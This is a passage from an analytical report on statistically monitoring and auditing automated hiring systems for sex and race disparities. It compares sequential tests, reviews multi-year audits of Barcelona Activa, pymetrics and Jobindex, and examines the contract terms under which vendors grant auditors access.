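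Applicants for the same vacancy compete, so when one gets the last interview slot, the others lose it. The auditor can avoid this problem by making one bet per vacancy, after the employer has decided on every applicant. The bet is on the difference between the men's and women's selection rates. This also keeps a shift in who applies for which jobs from looking like unequal treatment.

Chugg and colleagues tried their betting test on credit-default, census and health-insurance data, using models known to be unfair. They compared it with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of data. Without a correction, the repeated test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-positive rate above 50%. With the halving correction, it was slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected test then exceeded its target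 error rate in quite a few trials, but the betting test did not. None of these datasets involved hiring, and they didn't compare the betting test with a CUSUM.

A rough comparison is possible for the running example, with 400 applicants of each sex a month and a true ratio of 0.80.

| Method | False alarms if treatment is equal | Average time to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected monthly test | 46% chance each year | 2.1 months |
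| Monthly test with Bonferroni correction | 5% chance each year | 5.9 months |
| Control chart with limits at 3σ | Once in about 31 years | 8.5 months |
| CUSUM for gaps against women only | Once in about 28 years | 3.7 months |
| Betting with the ideal fixed stake | At most a 5% chance, ever | 1.7 months |

The last row makes betting look better than it is, because it assumes that the auditor guesses the best stake and that the gap exists from the first day. If the system is fair for the first six months, a fixed stake of 0.15 will lose nearly all her money before the gap opens. The learning algorithm mostly prevents this by keeping stakes small while no gap appears. She can also divide her starting money into four parts and start a new game with one part each quarter. The total still has an expected value of 1, so the threshold of 20 still holds.

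A CUSUM suits an employer that expects a sudden change and has a stable baseline. A betting-based test is better for an outside auditor who must defend her error rate or has no trustworthy baseline.

### Audits with a limited number of queries

Some auditors cannot see an employer's records and can only submit test profiles to the hiring software. Each query may cost money or count towards a limit, so these auditors want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies how many queries they need.

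Their test allows a gap of five percentage points. After each query, it compares the best explanation of the results that assumes a larger gap with the best one that assumes a gap of five points or less. It reports a violation if the larger-gap explanation makes the results at least 16 times as likely as the other does, and compliance if the smaller-gap explanation makes them nearly five times as likely. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive.

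The audit was run 20 times on each of several neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it compared women with men. The auditor saw either the yes-or-no decision, a score between 0 and 1, or the logit, which is the raw number the network turns into a score.

| Model and true gap | Queries with decisions only | With scores | With logits |
|---|---|---|---|
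| California census data, 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Older "Adult" census data, 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The number of queries an audit needs depends more on the size of the gap than on the type of access. A gap of 17 points can be detected after a couple of hundred queries, but a gap of nine points takes thousands unless the auditor sees logits. Stopping early also reduced accuracy. For the nine-point gap, the sequential audit detected the violation in 75% of runs, while an audit using all 4,000 queries detected it every time. The sequential audit's other runs were inconclusive, and none falsely certified compliance.

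Pitsiorlas and colleagues had much more trouble with equal opportunity, which compares pass rates only among people who deserve to pass. For two models with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, the audit was inconclusive in 80% and 70% of runs. Using logits didn't reliably help. For two compliant models, audits usually reached a verdict with decisions but often ran out of queries with logits. A hiring auditor also wouldn't know who deserves to pass.

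The stopping thresholds come from a classical test for simpler problems, and here they give no exact guarantee against error. The score and logit versions also measure something slightly different from decisions. If an employer interviews everyone above 0.5, a gap in average scores may come entirely from people far below that line. An auditor could use scores to screen for problems, then check the decisions to confirm them.

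### The average so far and the value now

A monitor that updates after every decision can report either how fair the system has been on average since it started or how fair it is today. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* why the average can mislead. After t decisions, one more can move the average by at most 1/t, so it responds more slowly the longer the system has run.

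A hypothetical employer passes 30% of men and 30% of women for two years, with the same number of applicants each month. A software update then cuts the women's pass rate to 15%. The current month's ratio of the women's rate to the men's immediately drops to 0.50. The ratio of their average rates since the start is still 0.94 three months after the update, and takes 16 months to fall to 0.80. The employer could truthfully publish this average-based ratio throughout those 16 months.

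*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool that can use either the full history or a sliding window, such as the last 90 days. It plots each group's rate and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. When counts are small, it can pull estimates towards an expected value. Suppose the expected selection rate is 30% and carries the weight of 20 imaginary applicants. If two of 20 women pass, the tool would estimate their rate as 8/40, or 20%, instead of 10%. This prevents large swings in the first few days, but in this example it would also hide half of a real disparity, so an auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

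Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on the Google Play Store's content-moderation decisions for December 2025. Software handled more than 90% of cases in English and Italian throughout the month. For German, the daily automated share often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. An alarm based on single days would therefore have responded to the day of the week. Recruiters also work mostly on weekdays, so a hiring monitor should use whole-week windows.

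The error margin around a monitored figure can make either of two promises. A pointwise margin is right with 95% probability at any one moment, but someone who watches long enough will almost certainly see it fail. A uniform margin has a 95% chance of being right at every moment. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build monitors of both types. For a selection rate that does not change, Cano and colleagues give the margins after t applicants, where δ is the error rate:

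$$\varepsilon_{\text{pointwise}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2t}\,L} \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{uniform}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1}{t}\left(L + 2\ln\frac{\pi \ln t}{\sqrt{6}}\right)} \qquad \text{where } L = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 4,800 applicants and a δ of 5%, the pointwise margin is 2.0 percentage points. The uniform margin, which lets auditors check the figures at any time, is more than twice as wide, at 4.4 points. Both formulas are conservative because they hold for any selection rate.

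A changing rate is harder to track because old decisions reflect a system that no longer exists. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) explain their solution using a coin with an unknown starting bias, which shifts by a known amount after every toss, up after heads and down after tails. The monitor subtracts the accumulated shift from each result and averages the adjusted results to estimate the starting bias. It then adds the total shift back to estimate the current bias, using every toss, however old.

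They tested this on a simulated bank, where repaying a loan raises a customer's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The monitor tracked the difference in average scores between two groups, and its estimates matched the true value throughout. A bank that maximised profit ended up with a smaller difference than one that gave creditworthy people in both groups equal chances. An audit of single decisions would have ranked the two policies in the opposite order.

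The method depends on knowing how much each decision changes the next. In the simulation, a repayment adds exactly one point, but no employer knows how much rejecting a woman today will lower the next woman's chances, whether by discouraging her from applying or by changing the data for the next model. A sliding window or a CUSUM is therefore more realistic for hiring. The auditor can show the average since launch beside the current figure, but should use only the current figure to decide whether to raise an alarm.

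### Reweighting to a fixed mix of applicants

None of these methods can tell why a pooled ratio moved. As the warehouse and engineering example showed, it can collapse when men and women start applying for different jobs. To follow treatment alone, the auditor fixes a standard mix of jobs and recalculates every month as if each group had applied in those proportions:

$$\text{adjusted rate of a group} = \sum_{\text{jobs}} (\text{fixed share of the job}) \times (\text{group's selection rate for the job})$$

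In the next example, both the mix of applicants and their treatment change. In the first quarter, 600 men and 600 women apply for each of two jobs. Among both men and women, 40% of customer service applicants and 10% of analyst applicants pass. In the second quarter, more men apply to customer service, more women apply to be analysts, and women's selection rates fall slightly in both jobs.

| Second quarter | Men: applied / passed | Women: applied / passed | Impact ratio |
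|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 800 / 320 (40%) | 400 / 144 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Analyst | 400 / 40 (10%) | 800 / 64 (8%) | 0.80 |
| Both jobs, unadjusted | 1,200 / 360 (30%) | 1,200 / 208 (17.3%) | 0.58 |
| Both jobs, half and half | 25% | 22% | 0.88 |

The unadjusted ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.58. With the applicant mix held at half and half, it falls only to 0.88, and that smaller drop is the part due to treatment. The change in mix alone would have lowered the ratio to 0.67, based on applying the first quarter's selection rates to the second quarter's applicants. The 95% interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.76 to 1.02, so even the remaining disparity could be due to chance.

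The auditor can get the same answer by weighting individual people. A third of the women applied to customer service, but the fixed mix puts half there, so each of those women counts as 1.5 applicants. Each woman who applied to be an analyst counts as 0.75. Chugg and colleagues build similar weights into the betting test to handle data that over-represent some people. They have to reduce the stakes to match the largest weight, so the test takes longer.

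Reweighting fails when a group stops applying for a job altogether, because there is no selection rate to weight. The auditor can drop that job from every period or merge it with a similar one, and should report which she did. She should also choose the mix used for weighting before the series begins, and publish the unadjusted ratio in case the employer's own advertisements caused the shift in applicants.

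### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove discrimination, and the cause may be a fault in the records. An analyst should start with the easiest checks, looking for duplicated applications, decisions still pending, a recoded outcome, or a change in who answers the demographic questions. Next, she can recompute the ratio at a fixed mix and for each stage and job. If the gap remains, she can compare its start with the dates of software updates, new cut-offs and staff changes. A CUSUM helps to date the start, because the change probably began after the sum was last at zero. In the example that was month 2, so she would search from month 3 onwards and find the real change in month 5. Yearly figures like those from Barcelona could not date it so closely.

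The employer also has to decide what happens to applicants in the meantime. In the running example, 24 women lose their place every month at a ratio of 0.80, while a false alarm takes up a few days of an analyst's time. This is a reason to set two thresholds. Crossing the lower one would start the data checks. Crossing the higher one would stop automatic rejections, and either people would review those applicants or the vendor would restore the previous version. Roy and colleagues reach a similar view about hospitals. They say the right threshold depends on weighing the harm of delay against the burden of reviewing alarms, and that it can't be settled by statistics.

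Henzinger and colleagues (2023) suggest that alarms could trigger corrective measures or retraining. Cano and colleagues analyse programs that automatically change decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. Changing decisions this way would be legally risky in American hiring, because Title VII forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An employer can instead drop a requirement that the job does not need, repair the model or retrain its recruiters, and then apply the new procedure to everyone.

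If the investigation confirms a fault, correcting it helps only future applicants, so the employer should also reconsider those it rejected since the estimated start of the problem. This is another reason to estimate that date carefully. The employer should then restart the monitor, record the reason, and keep the baseline at the old, fair level. If it resets the baseline to the level that caused the alarm, a CUSUM will not raise another alarm when the disparity continues at that level.

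## What have audits of several years of hiring records found?

Three studies from 2026 each cover more than two years of records from a working hiring system. Galdón-Clavell examined the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, Bommasani and colleagues examined the recommendations of the games-based vendor pymetrics, and Kaya and Bogers examined the Danish recruitment agency Jobindex. All three studies found disparities, but they differ in how closely they track those disparities over time.

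| | Barcelona Activa | pymetrics | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 497,000 pairings of a candidate and a vacancy | 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers | 58,765 vacancies, 1,348,916 contacts with candidates |
| Period | September 2017 to September 2022 | December 2018 to December 2022 | April 2023 to July 2025 |
| Whose choices | Analysts searching a commercial platform | Software | Recruiters, software, and both together |
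| Groups compared | Sex, age, country of origin | Race and sex | Sex |
| Results by date | One measure, by year | None | All main measures, by month |

### Equal hiring, unequal shortlisting

Each entry in Barcelona Activa's records shows how far one candidate got with one vacancy: registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded. Galdón-Clavell compared selection rates at the steps that left a record, then repeated the comparison within salary bands, contract types, sectors and age groups.

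Women and men appeared to fare about equally by the end of the process. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. This drop was not statistically significant. It would have been with more than about 3,300 hires, so the result must rest on fewer hires than that, a small part of the data. The list of hires is also probably incomplete.

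Shortlisting rates, based on far more entries, were less equal.

| Vacancies | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work and clearly worse for the rest. However, the salary figures cover only some of the vacancies. The agency shortlisted 11.89% of men across all entries, more than in any of the three salary bands, so many entries must fall outside the bands, perhaps because the employer stated no salary.

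The gap also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics. It rose in healthcare, where they were already 70.7% of matched candidates, and did not change significantly in the other 15 sectors.

Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people to. This is slightly overstated, because a profile may reflect the kind of work a person wants. Education is another possible explanation. The agency shortlisted candidates with higher education at rates 40% to 42% below those of high-school graduates, and women made up about 60% of several of the more educated groups but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. If half the candidates came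 from those more educated groups and half had a secondary certificate, and the agency shortlisted men and women with the same education at the same rate, women's overall shortlisting rate would still be about 0.89 times men's. The agency would then have to ask whether its vacancies justified passing over educated people.

The absence of people aged 55 and over, which Galdón-Clavell calls structural, seems quite likely to come from a fault in the dataset, such as an age limit or a data-cleaning rule. Discrimination by analysts or employers would reduce the number of older people on shortlists but would not remove them from the list of registered candidates.

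The figures for country of origin are less reliable. The agency shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of those from other EU countries and 6.48% of those from outside the EU, so the ratios to the Spanish rate were 0.57 and 0.63. Galdón-Clavell treats these as indicative because she had no data on language skills or recognition of foreign qualifications. There also seems to be an error. She puts the non-EU group at 242 people and the share of it that the agency forwarded to employers at 0.077%, but one person would be 0.41% of that group.

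### Did Barcelona's gap really narrow?

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to about 9%. When smaller shares of both men and women are shortlisted, the gap in percentage points tends to shrink even if women's chances relative to men's stay the same, so the impact ratio is a better test.

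Galdón-Clavell does not state the yearly rates for each sex, but readers can estimate them by assuming that the overall rate lies midway between the two.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's shortlisting rate (estimate) | 21.3% | 9.7% |
| Women's shortlisting rate (estimate) | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Impact ratio (estimate) | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The disparity still narrows even if 18% and 9% were the rates for men alone or for women alone. The ratio of women's rate to men's would rise from somewhere between 0.64 and 0.73 to about 0.86 or 0.87, moving women from clearly below the four-fifths line to above it. But the improvement is smaller than the change in percentage points suggests. If the ratio had stayed the same, the fall in overall rates alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, and that cut is more than half of the total reduction.

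The rise in the ratio is somewhat surprising, because stricter selection usually lowers it. In the bell-curve model of scores used earlier, the 2017 rates correspond to a quarter of a standard deviation between men's and women's average scores. If that difference had stayed the same while the agency became twice as selective, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.63. Something besides tougher competition must have changed, such as the mix of vacancies, the people who registered, the platform or the analysts' habits.

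Another weakness of the comparison is that the 2017 data start in September and the 2022 data end in September. If employers advertise different jobs before Christmas, some of the change could be seasonal. Galdón-Clavell also does not break down the yearly figures by salary, contract or sector, so it is unclear whether the disparity in full-time work narrowed too.

### Adverse impact in a tenth of positions

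Pymetrics applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. A model built for each position converts the results into a score between 0 and 1 and, by default, recommends everyone who scores above 0.5. Over the four years, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. In this pooled data, the lowest ratio to the white rate was 0.90, for Black applicants, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

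The position-level results of Bommasani and colleagues, after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, look very different.

| Group | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
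| White | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the result. Comparing each group with the group that had the highest rate at that position exaggerates disparities a little, because the highest of several uncertain rates is often partly luck. But Black and Hispanic applicants are similar in number, so this would affect both groups about equally, and only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

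Fewer than a quarter of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 80% of the affected applications. Among occupations with enough positions to compare, the share of positions with adverse impact ranged from 3.1% in sales to 16.7% in computing and mathematics. Sex made little difference by itself, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. It mattered more in combination with race. 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men.

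Stanford HAI reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 31%, which is higher because some people applied to several positions. Neither figure shows how many the software wrongly rejected, since it still recommended many applicants for these positions. If it had recommended Black and Asian applicants for such positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 of the 115,317 from Asian applicants would have passed.

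Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. The study probably misses some adverse impact, because most applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few who did. But it also applies an American rule to applicants from all over the world, so American law may not cover some of the 82 positions.

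The dataset includes the date of every application, but Bommasani and colleagues pooled the four years for all of these results. Their figures therefore can't show whether newer models were fairer than older ones, or whether the disparities grew or shrank.

### What ordinary audits found, or would have found

Galdón-Clavell argues that a compliance audit like New York's would have judged Barcelona's system non-discriminatory. She bases this on the overall comparison of registered and hired candidates. But New York's rules concern the software's output, and Barcelona's records don't allow a selection rate to be calculated for the software. Judged by the nearest available outcome, the analyst's shortlist, the system would have fallen short of the four-fifths threshold in 2017, with a ratio of about 0.69, and met it in 2022, with about 0.87. Her claim therefore depends on which outcome and year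 are used.

She is right that any audit of overall figures would have missed how concentrated the disparity was in full-time and mid-salary work. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits and stands to gain from her call for continuous monitoring. The EU funded the Barcelona study through a research project called FINDHR, whose page on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists Eticas among the pioneers in auditing digital services.

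BABL AI audited pymetrics for New York's law. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year of the four-year study. It reports pooled ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, with an overall verdict of "PASS". Pymetrics did the calculations, and BABL AI checked documents and samples of the data. The summary has no results for individual positions.

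The tables in the summary also disagree on the number of men. One lists 197,821, while the rows of another, which splits the men by ethnicity, add up to 237,416. The first table probably has the labels for men and women swapped, because switching them makes the selection rates match.

The figures for race have a second problem. The pass rate is 53.0% for Black men and 56.3% for Black women, but only 50.7% for all Black applicants. This is possible only if the software rejected almost all of the roughly 4,200 Black applicants whose sex was unknown. The same pattern appears for white, Asian and Hispanic applicants, so a calculation error is far more likely. Leaving out people of unknown sex gives ratios of about 0.94 for Black applicants and 0.89 for Asian applicants. These would not have changed the verdict, but adding up the figures would have shown that something was wrong.

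A later audit by the same firm, reprinted in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, covers 2024 and shows a different order.

| Group | 2022: selection rate | 2022: impact ratio | 2024: selection rate | 2024: impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.4% | 1.00 | 57.1% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 53.8% | 0.97 | 54.2% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 50.8% | 0.92 | 53.9% | 0.91 |
| Black | 50.7% | 0.92 | 59.0% | 1.00 |

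Black applicants went from the lowest selection rate of the four groups to the highest. This does not show that pymetrics had removed the disparities at individual positions. The pooled ratio was already above 0.90 in 2022 despite those disparities, and the 2024 summary has no position-level results either. The number of applicants who stated their race also fell by almost two-thirds, from about 443,000 to 157,000, so the mix of clients and jobs may have changed a great deal. The selection rate for Hispanic applicants rose slightly, but their impact ratio fell because another group had moved ahead and become the comparison group.

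Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, said in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that the extent of the bias had surprised her. She had expected the company to be an example of best practice, partly because it had published audits, and she thinks buyers tend to accept an audited product without questioning it.

### People the software rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant isn't recommended for any position they apply to. Group comparisons can't detect this, because the same people could fail at every position even if each position had an impact ratio of 1.00.

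Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They asked how often it would happen if each position kept its selection rate but made decisions independently of the others. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, they both reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If both use the same model, they both reject 40%, because anyone who fails once fails twice. For N applicants who each apply to the same number of positions, the baseline is

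$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j \in A_i}(1-s_j)$$

where Aᵢ is the set of positions that applicant i applied to and sⱼ is the selection rate at position j. The formula multiplies the rejection rates of each person's positions and then averages the results over everyone.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. As a rough comparison, if each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

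The 4% figure has received the most attention, but it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere they applied. The result for people with four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, roughly 3,600 of whom were rejected every time. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly.

Employers with entirely separate methods would also reject many of the same people if they agreed on who was qualified, so a rate above the baseline does not prove that the shared vendor caused it. Suppose half of applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 64% of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is then 42%, as at pymetrics. Four employers who judge independently would all reject about 8.5% of applicants, far above the 3.1% baseline and close to the observed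 10%.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by comparing pymetrics with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as the baseline predicted. For instance, 28.9% of invented applicants with four applications heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3%. But the experimenters designed the résumés to be equally appealing. This removed the differences in quality that make employers agree about real people, so one would expect a result close to independence. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection.

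The records show that pymetrics often reused people's earlier game results when they applied again. Someone who played badly one day could therefore have that result count in their applications for most of a year, whatever their ability. The company also supplied 42 of its models to more than one employer, although very few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

The researchers also tested whether people could avoid rejection everywhere by applying more widely. When pymetrics reran 939 past applicants through 495 models, everyone passed at least 52. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then drew models at random for each person from those that shared applicants with the models the person had actually faced. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. These numbers are approximate,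 because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. A model's recommendation only brings an application to a recruiter's attention, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

### Recruiters, software and both together

The Jobindex study compares the choices of people and software within the same company. For 21,695 vacancies, recruiters searched the database themselves without checking the software's list of 100 candidates. For the other 37,070, they checked the list first and then usually searched for more people. Search results did not show candidates' names, photographs or sex. Kaya and Bogers identified sex from what candidates had once stated or from their first names. The trends were the same using stated sex alone.

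When recruiters searched alone, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates for the people they contacted averaged 0.813 over the 27 months. If the company had contacted the software's top candidates, it would have been 0.699. When recruiters used both their own searches and the software's recommendations, it was 0.854. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists and that seeing the recommendations improved the recruiters' own searches.

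The first part of this is well supported, at least for the software. In vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top candidates and 0.854 for the people contacted. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the improvement. Even among the people recruiters picked from the software's own list, the ratio was 0.791.

The claim that checking the list made recruiters fairer is much weaker, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for. The software made a list for every vacancy, including those where nobody looked at it, which provides a way to test the claim. Kaya and Bogers do not report the software's ratio for the skipped vacancies, but their figures for all vacancies and for the checked ones imply roughly 0.61.

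| Candidates | Recruiter skipped the list | Recruiter checked the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommendations | about 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Seen by the recruiter | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Opened by the recruiter | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted by the recruiter | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The software's recommendations were already about 0.05 more balanced for the checked vacancies before any recruiter acted. The balance among the people contacted differs by 0.04, so the kind of vacancy could explain the whole advantage of combining people and software. Kaya and Bogers report that advantage as 0.063, but their averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the difference between recruiters' searches after seeing the list (0.876) and searches without it (0.813).

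Another, simpler explanation for the high ratio in those later searches is that the software's list had disproportionately many men, and recruiters had already contacted some of them. A recruiter who wanted more candidates would then be choosing from a remaining group with relatively more women.

In both columns, the ratio is highest among the people whom recruiters contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to more careful thought, which is plausible, but they did not measure how carefully anyone read a CV. More balanced lists did not seem to be less relevant. The correlation between a list's balance and the share of candidates who responded positively was 0.067, which is positive but too weak to matter.

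Averages across all jobs again hide differences between job categories. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 categories. Men had the advantage even in some fields where most candidates were women, such as childcare, where the ratio was 0.73. In executive management, where 75% of the CVs belonged to men, women had the advantage, with a ratio of 1.39. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in a statistical model.

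Kaya and Bogers tested the monthly figures for trends, using a method that accounts for similarity between neighbouring months. When recruiters searched alone, the ratio for people contacted rose by about 0.003 a month, which was not statistically significant. In the last two months it was close to 1.00, although the recruiters had received no relevant training. An audit of only those two months would have found near-equality, even though the ratio averaged 0.81 overall.

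For vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio rose significantly in all five sets of candidates. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the strengths and weaknesses of the recommendations. But two of the five sets consist of the software's own recommendations, which recruiters do not choose. Jobindex never retrained the model during the study, so the ratio in those two sets must have risen because the CVs or the vacancies changed. The same change may explain much of the rise in the other three.

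### What caused the disparities?

None of the three studies used random assignment, and they differ in how many explanations they can rule out. The Barcelona records rule out the fewest because they contain so little about the searches, the analysts' reasons or the candidates' skills. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of who applied, how the platform searched and what the analysts decided. A disparity in mid-salary shortlisting could come from biased analysts, a biased search or a difference in qualifications, and each would need a different remedy.

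At Jobindex, the auditor can see where in the hiring process a gap opens or closes, because each vacancy has one list from the software and another from the recruiter. The software's list was clearly less balanced than the group of people contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the software may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs, but they cannot show this without training a second model on different data. The mix of occupations that were hiring also affects their ratios. Only the researcher who works for Jobindex had access to the data, so an independent check of these points would be more valuable.

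The pymetrics records show most clearly where the disparity arises. A recommendation depends only on the applicant's game results, the model and the cut-off, so recruiters cannot have caused the disparity in recommendations. It is less clear why the models favour some groups, and Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. One game, for example, measures risk-taking by having players inflate balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may reasonably be more cautious. She also suspects that the employees whose results were used to train the models were not very diverse.

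The study cannot support Stanford HAI's description of the tools as increasing racial bias, because it has no figures for the same employers hiring without pymetrics. A recruiter reading the same applicants' résumés might have produced larger or smaller disparities. Bommasani and colleagues also could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

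## On what terms do private companies let auditors in?

An auditor can gain access to a hiring system if the vendor agrees to share its data or code, an employer or agency shares its own records, a court orders a company to produce evidence, or a law gives auditors a right to that evidence. These routes differ most in who can prevent a second audit.

| Route | What the auditor usually gets | Who can prevent the next round | Example |
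|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's consent | Scores, code or models, often across many employers | The vendor | pymetrics |
| Deployer's records | Outcomes at each stage in one organisation | The deployer | Barcelona Activa |
| Court order | Evidence relevant to the case, mostly about the past | The judge, or the parties if they settle | *Mobley v. Workday* |
| Legal right | Whatever the law lists | The legislature | Large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act |

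Auditors and companies must also agree on how much of the software the auditor sees. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned numbers) and the trained model. Training data may reveal that a group is under-represented, but many different models can come from the same data, procedure or skeleton. An auditor therefore needs the trained model to see how the software will treat a given applicant. Access to the trained model ranges from black-box queries, where the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs, to the full set of learned numbers.

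Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. It exposes no code, and the same test still works after the vendor changes the model, which suits a recurring audit. They accept that it doesn't reveal the developers' intentions. But their claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong for hiring. A vendor could give the auditor a different version from the one its clients use, and clients' own settings affect who passes. Queries also can't show how many women applied for a job or how many got through, so an auditor needs the records of real applicants to calculate selection rates.

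### The pymetrics data use agreement

Bommasani and colleagues printed their contract with pymetrics as an appendix to their study, with names and dates removed. Under the contract, the university pays nothing for the data but must report its results to the company.

The first important clause of the contract limits the university to one research programme, described in an exhibit. The programme's main aim is to find out whether pymetrics' models all rate the same people highly or poorly. The exhibit also allows "various group-level analyses", and the researchers relied on that broad phrase to study race. Had the exhibit been narrower, they would have needed the company's written consent to calculate an impact ratio. Anyone planning a series of audits should keep the wording broad and name the later rounds.

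The security clauses take little effort to follow, however many years the audits continue. The university has to encrypt the data, keep a list of everyone with access and a log of when they use it, and never knowingly do anything that would let someone identify an applicant. It also can't pass the data to anyone else without the company's consent. This is more of a problem, because the company can prevent a second team from checking the results or a researcher at another university from taking over the series.

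The researchers must send pymetrics a draft at least 30 days before publication. The company can then make them delete its confidential information, which the contract defines as non-public information supplied in writing and clearly marked. It can also delay publication by another 30 days to file a patent. A delay of one or two months is tolerable for a yearly audit. The company cannot veto the findings, and it must let the researchers describe the data in enough detail to report their results completely and accurately.

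If the draft contains negative findings, pymetrics can start fixing the problem immediately and have its efforts described in the publication. This helps applicants, who would otherwise face a faulty model until the paper came out. But a later auditor needs to know when each fix took effect and how the old model scored people, and the contract doesn't entitle her to that information.

Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. This clause and the review period together give the company more power than either does alone. If the researchers submitted a critical draft on 1 March and the company gave notice the next day, the researchers could still publish in April, because their right to publish survives termination. But by then they might no longer have the data to run an extra analysis for a peer reviewer. Nothing suggests that pymetrics did this.

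The university must delete the data within 24 hours of the end of the term, or earlier if it finishes or abandons the project. Access ran until 31 December 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues presented their study in June 2026. Anyone who now wants year-by-year results, which the study lacks, will probably have to negotiate with the company again. After deletion, a later auditor who has to change a definition can't recalculate the baseline figures to match.

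Two other features of the contract could end a series of audits early. The university must cover the company's losses from claims arising out of the university's use of the data. Read broadly, this might include a discrimination claim based on the published findings, and a small auditing organisation could hardly take that risk. The contract also has no provision for a sale of the company, although pymetrics changed hands in August 2022. The terms suggested in the table would suit a yearly audit better.

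| Subject | pymetrics agreement | Better for a yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of data | One database, with no duty to update it | A new extract each year with the same applicant IDs |
| Length | Fixed term, extended only if both sides agree in writing | Several rounds, binding on any new owner |
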